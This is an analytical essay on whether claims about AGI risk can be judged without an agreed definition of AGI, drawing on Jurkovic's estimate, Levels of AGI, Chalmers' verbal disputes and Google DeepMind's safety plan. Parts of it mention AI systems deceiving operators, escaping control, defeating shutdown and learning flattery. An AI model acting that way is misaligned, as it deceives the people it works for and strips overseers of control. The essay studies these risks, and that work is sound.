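# Evaluating Claims about AGI Risk without an Agreed Definition of AGI

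## What claims about AGI risk say and how AGI is defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only filters spam. Beyond that, researchers, companies and campaigners agree on little about what the term means. Many of them also make claims about how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe, how bad the harm would be, when it could happen, and whether existing safeguards are good enough. Some people conclude that nobody can assess such claims until the field has defined AGI. Others think the claims can be assessed without an agreed definition. Still others want a single measurable definition, or would replace the term with thresholds for specific abilities.

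### The parts of a risk claim

On November 26, 2026, Nikola Jurkovic published an open letter to his family on X. Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. He wrote that without "a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development" the probability that "humanity is destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" is about that of a coin toss (Faisal, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, 2026). This sentence has all five parts a risk claim can have: a system, a date, a harm, a probability and a set of safeguards. Each part contains a term that people could dispute.

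The claim is about "frontier AI", which usually means the most capable models of the day. Jurkovic added that AI systems could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027, and that self-improving systems could then keep accelerating beyond human control. Many people would call such a system AGI, while others would use that term for something weaker and call this a superintelligence. It is also unclear which tasks "surpass" covers, since pocket calculators already surpass everyone at long division.

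The claim's deadline, the end of 2030, may be less firm than it looks, because disempowerment, unlike extinction, may not have a date. If governments and firms let AI systems take over their decisions bit by bit, two careful historians could date the loss of power years apart.

"Disempowered" is also the most contested word in the description of the harm. In one of the three scenarios that worry Jurkovic most, political and business leaders hand too much decision-making power to machines, and people watching the same events will disagree about how much is too much. His shorter-range estimate has a similar problem. He gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an AI system has taken over or because something has badly disrupted everyday life. A reader cannot tell how much of that probability belongs to each of these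 very different outcomes.

Jurkovic presents his probability estimates as personal assessments and has acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers do. The next four years will happen only once, so his coin-toss estimate can't come from counting how often disaster occurs. It expresses his degree of confidence, and people disagree about what evidence would justify that confidence.

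The safeguard is the slowdown, and it makes the whole estimate conditional. The overall probability of harm depends on three further numbers:

P(harm) = P(harm | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(harm | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Jurkovic's coin toss is P(harm | no slowdown), the first term on the right. If, for illustration, the chance of no slowdown is 60 percent and the risk with a slowdown is 10 percent, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34 percent. Someone who thought a slowdown nearly certain could accept the coin toss and still put the overall risk near 10 percent. How long or deep a slowdown must be to count as "substantial" is also an open question.

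People can easily leave out parts of a claim when they repeat it. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) doesn't mention a slowdown. Something similar happened in September 2026 to an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported that the estimate covered the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the figure assumed a lack of proper safeguards. Twelve days later, The Irish Times published *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If that headline refers to the same estimate, it shortened the period by about six years.

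### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. He meant machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can learn and work with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Hardly anyone noticed, but the term appeared in a discussion of risk from the start.

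A group of AI researchers came up with the term "AGI" again a few years later. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title was too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel recalled that he did not love the phrase but preferred it to the other suggestions, and that he learned of Gubrud's article only years later.

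The name "AGI" was meant to criticize other AI research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which some researchers saw as a distraction from the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's research.

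The term AGI now covers less than it once did. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), it at first covered anything a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to only the economically valuable ones.

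### How people define AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter measures AGI by paid work, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes this to mean that employers would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job. This is one of several readings, since "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. A system that took over highly paid office jobs would meet the wage standard long before it met the hours standard. The definition also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and infer that physical work probably doesn't count. They also object that some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear price, and that laws or customs may keep a capable system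 out of jobs it could do, so a measure of economic value would lag behind ability.

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. They rate a system by performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and by generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). They also include a Level 0, below the five levels in the table, for software with no AI in it.

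| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI (originally "Virtuoso") |
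| 5 | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The rating depends on the level a system reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at a few tasks and poor at a few others. Narrow systems have a separate column, where AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at Level 5. Autonomy has its own scale because people can choose to let a very capable system do little on its own.

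The ladder is most useful for showing how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's AGI at about Level 4 and Legg's older phrasing, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, at Level 2. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day already were AGIs, they were describing Level 1. Morris and colleagues expect different dangers at different levels: mostly human misuse below Level 3, mass job displacement around Level 3, and the more extreme scenarios, such as a system that deceives its operators, at Levels 4 and 5. The claim that AGI could be catastrophic is therefore much bolder if "AGI" means Level 1 than if it means Level 4.

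The ladder is unfinished as a test, though. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, and they decline to say what share of them a system must pass, though they guess it will be very high and probably below 100 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also finds that the step from percentiles to levels needs more specification. Generality has only two grades, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and they offer five grades instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

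Another approach uses a profile of mental abilities drawn from psychology. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and ...". They base their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence, and convert test results in ten domains into a score on which 100 percent means AGI. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also sets out a taxonomy of human cognition, and says that earlier efforts covered only part of it and lacked solid comparisons with human performance. Both papers score each ability separately against human results, which shows weaknesses that an average would hide. However, a test written for people may not measure the same ability in a machine.

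François Chollet, who created a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can become good at any task without being able to cope with a new one. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system knew before it began, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the new task is from anything it has encountered. If two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar game, but one needs ten rounds of practice and the other needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A definition of AGI based on this one would also have to specify a level of efficiency, and the human level is the obvious candidate.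 Chollet does not present his definition of intelligence as the one true definition.

A system could do very well by the Charter's definition but badly by Chollet's if its developers had trained it, at enormous cost, on nearly every job. That system is as disruptive as any other if the concern is unemployment, but Chollet's measure may be more informative for someone worried about an AI that adapts to whatever its operators do to stop it.

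### Superintelligence and "powerful AI"

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans across most or all cognitive tasks. It differs from AGI in level of ability, but the two terms are easily confused. In Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or consciousness. He treats generality and level of ability as independent, since calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

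Definitions of superintelligence also differ in how far an AI must surpass humans. On Morris and colleagues' ladder, a general system becomes a superintelligence as soon as it outperforms every human. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose definitions Todd lists, requires a much larger lead. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human scored 160, an AI would need 161 to meet the first definition and 280 to meet the second.

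Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids "AGI" because it sounds too much like science fiction, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people hesitate to call OpenAI's latest model an AGI. He prefers "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data center. This is a higher bar than the median skilled adult, and it includes quantity, which the definitions of AGI above leave out. One genius-level system that only a few people can afford to run poses different risks from millions of copies working at once.

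### Why "human-level" is incomplete

Nearly all of these definitions compare machines with a person, who may be unskilled, the median of those who have the skill, a well-educated adult, or the best human alive. Todd argues for using skilled people because employers do not hire at random. That is sensible for questions about jobs, but an amateur is a better comparison when the question is whether a chatbot could help an amateur build a weapon.

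A definition of AGI also needs to specify which tasks count. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks but require metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a set of tests that includes cooking in a stranger's kitchen, which no system without a body could pass.

Comparisons between machines and people also depend on the conditions each works under. A reader commenting on Todd's essay observed that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with tools and time and that, for example, a mathematician with pencil and paper can do far more than one without, and software extends that again. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison may use tools, including AI, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. They lean toward comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern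 safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. They rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work.

"Human-level at translation" is therefore an incomplete claim. A tester could check a more specific one, such as "at least as accurate as the median professional translator, on commercial contracts, with the same dictionaries and two hours per document".

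### A test for verbal disputes

Because "AGI" has so many meanings, an argument about it may be only about the word. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel were can still disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel. He did if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

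Chalmers proposes barring the disputed word. The parties then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would at least partly settle the original dispute. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and can argue about that, and if they don't, the dispute was probably verbal. If the new sentence contains another word whose meaning is unclear, they bar that word too and repeat the process. For arguments of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests using subscripts, so that one side's meaning becomes AGI₁ and the other's AGI₂, and then asking whether the two sides disagree about either.

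He offers this as a rule of thumb, with one exception. Some words may be so basic that the disagreement can't be stated without them. "Good" would be one in a language that had no other moral term. "AGI" is far less basic, since it can be paraphrased in many ways.

The same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. Agreement can also be verbal, since two people may both predict AGI by 2030 but expect quite different machines. Some verbal questions matter a great deal. What counts as murder is partly a question about a word, and people go to prison over the answer. A contract or statute that mentions AGI would raise the same kind of question. As Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, calling a dispute merely verbal implies that it should stop. The diagnosis therefore needs some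 care, because a mistaken one would shut down an argument worth having.

In a hypothetical dispute, Ana says AGI will arrive by 2030 and Ben says it will not. They agree to stop using the term and give probabilities for two plainer statements about the end of 2030.

| Statement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | 80% | 75% |
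| Some AI system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, physical work included | 15% | 10% |

Gaps of five points are too small to explain why Ana and Ben gave opposite and firm yes-or-no answers. Ana was defining AGI as Level 2 of the ladder and Ben was using a broad reading of OpenAI's Charter, so their dispute was entirely or almost entirely about what the term means.

Suppose Ben had answered 30 percent to the first statement. He and Ana would still disagree by fifty points without using the word, so their dispute is only partly verbal, and they can ask why their estimates differ. Perhaps Ben expects that AI systems will still be unable to learn on the job. "Learn" may be ambiguous too, since Ana might count a system that keeps good notes and Ben might not. They can avoid that word as well and ask whether a system will do a job better in its fiftieth week than in its first.

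Ana and Ben could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about Jurkovic's coin toss, because a forecast of what a system can do doesn't cover what harm it would do or how people would try to prevent it. If they can't agree on what "disempowered" means, they can stop using that word too, and ask how likely it is that by the end of 2030 some government will try to shut down an AI system and fail.

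## The case that AGI is too poorly defined for its risks to be assessed

Ana and Ben could sort out their disagreement because each had a definition in mind and would state it. Skeptics think that in the real debate, people often have no definition or won't state one. Some say that nobody can test a claim about something undefined. Others object that every definition of AGI contains a judgment about what matters, that companies and politicians benefit from the word, or that reaching AGI would not change the danger much. These objections often appear in the same essay, but they rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

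### Claims that nobody could test

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety, in which it said that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might cause severe harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch that the concept is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". Google replied that a strict definition was "not central to our argument" (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*).

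*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning that Khlaaf's short remark leaves out. The paper is mainly about what AI researchers should aim for, and it describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. Four of them are relevant to whether a risk claim is testable, while the other two, about how goals become fashionable and who gets to choose them, have little to do with it.

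The trap called Supercharging Bad Science begins with underspecification, which means using a goal or concept too vague for the work that rests on it. One result is that nobody can refute the claims. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia then said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold. As a result, people who predicted AGI by 2026 and people who predicted the opposite could both claim to have been right.

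Underspecifying AGI also weakens tests for it. Researchers still argue about whether benchmarks for "language understanding" measure understanding. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this a problem of external validity, though the more usual term is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A forecaster who infers from rising test scores that AGI is two years away needs to show that the scores track AGI, which is hard to do without defining AGI.

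The Illusion of Consensus occurs when people seem to agree because they use the same word, but mean different things by it. If a thousand researchers signed a statement that AGI is dangerous, a reader would probably overestimate how much they agree.

Generality Debt is the habit of relying on a system's flexibility to put off hard decisions, including what the system is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who observe that engineers normally test a product under "standard operating conditions", such as an elevator's maximum load. A system that its makers advertise for any task in any environment has no standard conditions, so testers can't know which ones to try. This problem would remain even if everybody agreed that AGI means a machine that can do anything. It already affects the general-purpose models on sale today.

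The vagueness of "AGI" weakens claims about dates more than claims about harm. Nobody can say at exactly what height a person becomes tall, but a builder can still find out whether tall people hit their heads on a beam by asking a few who are well over two meters. Similarly, someone may claim that AI systems better than every human at every cognitive task would escape their operators' control. Almost anyone would call such systems AGI or something beyond it, so the unclear cases don't matter. The claim is hard to test because no such system exists yet, and a sharper definition would not change that. The claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 does need a sharper definition, because it predicts when AI will first count as AGI, and people don't agree on what counts.

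Khlaaf's objection also doesn't apply to claims that don't mention AGI, such as Jurkovic's coin toss, which refers to frontier AI, a slowdown and the end of 2030. That claim does use the word "disempowered", which is open to the same complaint. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend "highly specific" language, and they say they can't rule out that some work could keep AGI as a goal and still avoid the traps. Their argument is a good reason to rewrite vague risk claims, but not to dismiss specific ones.

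### Mueller's claim that the concept is empty

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further than Khlaaf and calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), a summary from the Internet Governance Project, the research group Mueller directs, attributes the fear of extinction to three connected fallacies. These are that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's, that machines have goals and a wish to survive (anthropomorphism), and that a machine that reasons better than people would gain power over physical resources and institutions as a result. The Journal of Cyber Policy published the argument as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

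Calling AGI meaningless is in tension with calling the fear of it mistaken. If "AGI could kill everyone" has no meaning, then neither does "AGI could not kill everyone." A skeptic can call the claim undefined without offering a definition, but needs one to call it false. The most charitable reading of Mueller is probably that "AGI" has no agreed meaning, and that what most people mean by it, a machine with a humanlike mind, will not exist.

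On that reading, the events of 2026 challenge Mueller's first point. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9 percent when the testing software preserved its reasoning between steps. Whether or not this is "general intelligence", broad competence in a machine is no longer a confused idea. The point about anthropomorphism is sound as a warning, but many risk claims don't depend on machines having humanlike desires, just as a chess program can beat people without wanting anything. Mueller's remaining point, that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, holds up best, because a test score is not evidence of who would give a system access to money, laboratories or weapons.

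### Values and essentially contested concepts

Even exact definitions would not settle the argument if people disagreed about which one to adopt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health and well-being, terms that assume certain conditions or abilities are desirable. They use the name "Presuming Value-Neutrality" for the trap of presenting such a choice as purely technical. OpenAI's Charter, for example, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which gives no weight to raising one's own children.

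Choosing to assess AGI can also imply a judgment about how AI will develop. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) describe AGI as the successful completion of a project to automate human labor. They want more research on AI that helps people do their work, and they don't think the technology has to develop toward full automation. Anyone who starts by asking "How dangerous will AGI be?" has already accepted part of a forecast that Unger and Narayanan reject.

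In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described disputes of this kind as disputes over "essentially contested concepts". People will always disagree about the proper use of such a concept, and reasonably so, because the disagreement goes to the core of the concept. For example, a chemist can settle whether a picture was painted in oils, but no laboratory test can settle whether it is a work of art, even though both sides may have good arguments. Gallie set out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and AGI meets some of them better than others.

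| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term credits something with a valued achievement | Partly: companies building AGI use it this way, but people who fear AGI do not |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: breadth, level of skill, autonomy and learning, among others |
| People can give the parts different weights | Yes: the Charter stresses paid work, Chollet efficient learning |
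| The meaning can change as circumstances do | Yes: most of the field dropped physical tasks when robotics fell behind |
| Each side knows that others dispute its usage, and defends its own | Partly: researchers who publish definitions do, but many speakers offer no definition to defend |
| All sides trace the concept to a shared exemplar | Doubtful |
| Continued competition could plausibly improve on the exemplar | Unclear, since the exemplar is in doubt |

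The biggest problem is that AGI has no undisputed example, and Astra is the subject of the dispute. By contrast, people who argue about art agree on many masterpieces, and people who argue about democracy can point to a common tradition. The human mind is the obvious substitute for an example, but people value different things in it, and some definitions of AGI don't require a machine to resemble it.

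Gallie used the last two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from words that merely cover several ideas. By that standard, "AGI" looks more like such a word. This makes the dispute easier to manage than one about art, because people can give each idea its own name, as Chalmers proposes with his subscripts, and study it separately.

Even if AGI met all seven conditions for a contested concept, people could still assess claims about it. Democracy is a standard example of such a concept, yet political scientists study whether democracies fight one another. They state a rule for what counts as a democracy, do the analysis, and then check whether the answer changes under a different rule. A researcher could test the claim that AGI raises the risk of catastrophe in the same way. If the answer is similar under every serious definition, the dispute about values doesn't affect it.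 If the answer changes, the researcher has learned which part of the definition it depends on.

It is harder to keep values out of the description of the harm. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Google DeepMind's paper leaves it to society to decide whether a harm short of the extreme cases is severe. Two people could agree on exactly what a system will do to the job market and still disagree about whether to call the result a catastrophe.

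### Who gains from the word

The AI Now Institute has called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute also thinks that the promise of AGI sustains investment in data centers, which entrenches the few companies that own them. It criticizes warnings of extinction too, arguing that they describe flawed systems as all-powerful and so encourage people to adopt those systems and feed the idea of an arms race with China.

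Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why a vague promise can be more useful to a company than a precise one. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product either arrives or disappoints. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilization at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can check it now. Promoters of a broad technology can also change its name or purpose after a disappointment, whereas insulin's narrow purpose made failure hard to recover from. Venture capital fits this pattern because it backs companies that have no immediate profits but could grow enormously. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, add that definitions of AGI tend to suit the financial interests of whoever offers them.

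Politicians also use this vocabulary. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", using a new label for frontier AI. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such terms distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect public concern. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the whole debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this dream still influences the discussion.

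Much of this is persuasive as an account of why people talk about AGI so much. It is weaker as a reason to think that the claims are false. Moon landings were science fiction once, too. How much an interested party's warning should count depends on when that party would issue it:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose a listener initially puts the probability of serious danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If a company would be equally likely to issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener should stay at 10 percent. If the company is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Self-interest makes a company's likelihood of warning depend less on whether the danger is real, so the warning is weaker evidence. It would be evidence against the danger only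 if companies were more likely to warn when there was none, and the critics have not shown that.

The speakers' interests also differ. Jurkovic works for a nonprofit, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher whom Sinha mentions, publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Both probably have less to gain from alarm than a chief executive who is raising money. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the company leaders who now want to slow AI down have self-serving motives, but still warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, found the AI risk community full of well-meaning experts. He complains that laws to stop AGI from controlling society distract from the question of how AI companies might control it.

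That complaint doesn't depend on how capable the systems are, so it still stands after the progress of 2026. That progress does count against the skeptics' technical claims. Salvaggio described the machines as "hopelessly stupid" in October 2025, and the AI Now Institute endorsed the view that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. Astra's results in unfamiliar environments are hard to reconcile with either description. Deep hype remains a fair criticism of promises without a date. Jurkovic's estimate of 5 to 20 percent for the 2027 holidays has a date, so anyone will be able to see whether the celebrations take place, although a single outcome won't show whether the estimate was sensible.

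### Whether AGI is a milestone

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think arguments about the definition of AGI are mostly beside the point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without behaving like a separate species. A few weeks later, they applied this view to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil.

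Their point of comparison is the Manhattan Project. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and its effects are immediate, so the bomb was a real milestone. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects. Nobody will be sure when it has arrived, they argue, because each type of definition fails in its own way:

- Definitions based on impact, such as the Charter's, describe the world and not the system. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients.
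- Definitions based on internal workings, such as real understanding, are hard to apply because nobody can observe those workings well.
- Definitions based on behavior usually come down to benchmarks, and developers can build systems that beat a benchmark without being of much use.

They also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is how much it can change in the world. People decide how much power to grant, so in their view no level of capability makes human control impossible. They expect the economic effects to take decades, because firms have to develop products, retrain workers and reorganize. They conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI has no implications for safety policy.

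The September 2026 announcements fit this account fairly well. Anyone who wanted to know whether Astra was dangerous still had to look at what it could do and what it had access to, and Brockman's remark did not help with either. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

The argument has two weak points when applied to catastrophic risk. First, slow adoption delays economic effects, but some harms don't depend on widespread adoption. A single group with a capable model might carry out a devastating cyberattack before most firms had adopted one. Second, the distinction between capability and power is reassuring only if people withhold power from capable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect strong business incentives against deploying AI without adequate oversight, backed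 by regulation where necessary, while Jurkovic fears that leaders will hand over too many decisions. Annual records of how much authority companies and governments give AI systems would help show which forecast is right.

Kapoor and Narayanan allow one important exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. They doubt this would produce unlimited acceleration, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They add that a system could meet a definition of AGI and be far from recursive self-improvement, or the reverse.

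The exception has since become more prominent. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with the forecasters behind a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Kapoor et al. (2025) agree that AI is mostly a normal technology before "strong AGI" arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He also insists that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics, and still maintains that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. These statements are consistent with the claim that AGI as people usually define it is not a milestone, but not with the broader claim that no milestone exists, because Narayanan and Kapoor have named a candidate.

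*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives rely on AI for most or all of their big decisions, and the post's author finds it hard to imagine such a system that isn't AGI or close to it. The objection is partly about the word "normal", but it also shows how far someone can accept the capabilities that worry risk researchers and still reject their conclusions.

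It is also unclear whether the normal-technology view is testable. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology conceded that contradictory worldviews can each "seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". The joint statement helps because it contains predictions with dates. According to the statement, AI systems will probably have reached the ceiling of existing benchmarks by 2028, but will remain unsuitable through at least 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability.

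The test that bears most directly on risk, whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, is already under way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the systems will have moved closer to the one development that Narayanan and Kapoor agree could break their framework, whatever that development is called.

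## The case that risk claims do not need an agreed definition

Google responded to Khlaaf's objection by playing down the need for a tighter definition of AGI. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company's approach "can apply to more than one definition of AGI". The paper in dispute, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is a research plan for preventing severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Most of the plan would make just as much sense without the word "AGI".

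### A plan with an illustrative definition

In their Google DeepMind plan, Shah and colleagues do adopt a definition of AGI. They describe an "Exceptional AGI", Level 4 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, which performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They use this level only as an illustration, because different harms require different abilities and no single level marks where the danger begins.

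Even this definition is incomplete, as its co-author Samuel Albanie accepted in episode 45 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). Someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. For juggling, Albanie suggested people who can manage perhaps three balls.

On the same day, the company published a shorter announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). It sets a lower bar for AGI, describing it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". All four authors also co-wrote the longer paper, so they presumably did not think the difference affected their case.

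The plan sorts dangers into four areas, according to who, if anyone, intends the harm:

- Misuse: a user tells the system to do something harmful that its developer did not intend, such as attacking a power grid.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving a persuasive answer that it knows to be false.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it, as when it overloads a power line because nobody told it that the line needed repair.
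- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

None of these descriptions includes a level of ability, and Shah and colleagues say that they apply to AI in general. Under their definition of "knowingly", a system knows whatever it could in principle predict from what is inside it or its training, even if it can't put that into words. For example, a chatbot makes a mistake if it jokes about death to someone at a funeral and has no way of knowing where that person is, but it is misaligned if it has learned to flatter people because its trainers rewarded flattery.

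The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It aims to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, to train systems to pursue the intended goals, and to limit the damage if that training fails. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering and set structural risks aside because a developer can't fix them alone. Jurkovic's scenario in which leaders hand too many decisions to machines would therefore mostly fall outside the plan under any definition of AGI.

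### What the plan assumes

The plan depends much less on its definition of AGI than on five assumptions about how AI will develop.

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue, meaning that developers will keep building systems that learn and search, using ever more computing power and data. They note that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and cite an analysis that found a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's to be feasible by 2030. Albanie told Filan that a new network design would not break this assumption, but building AI by uploading human brains would. If progress stalled, much of their plan would become irrelevant, but so would much of the danger. If a different method took over, Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink the plan.

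Shah and colleagues also assume that there is no human ceiling, meaning that AI won't stop improving when it matches the best people. The best chess program was rated 3643 in 2024, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. That gap gives the program an expected score of about 99 percent. AlphaFold also outperforms every scientist at its task. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems are becoming more general. They also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level and found none. Not finding one is weaker evidence than the chess ratings, as they more or less admit.

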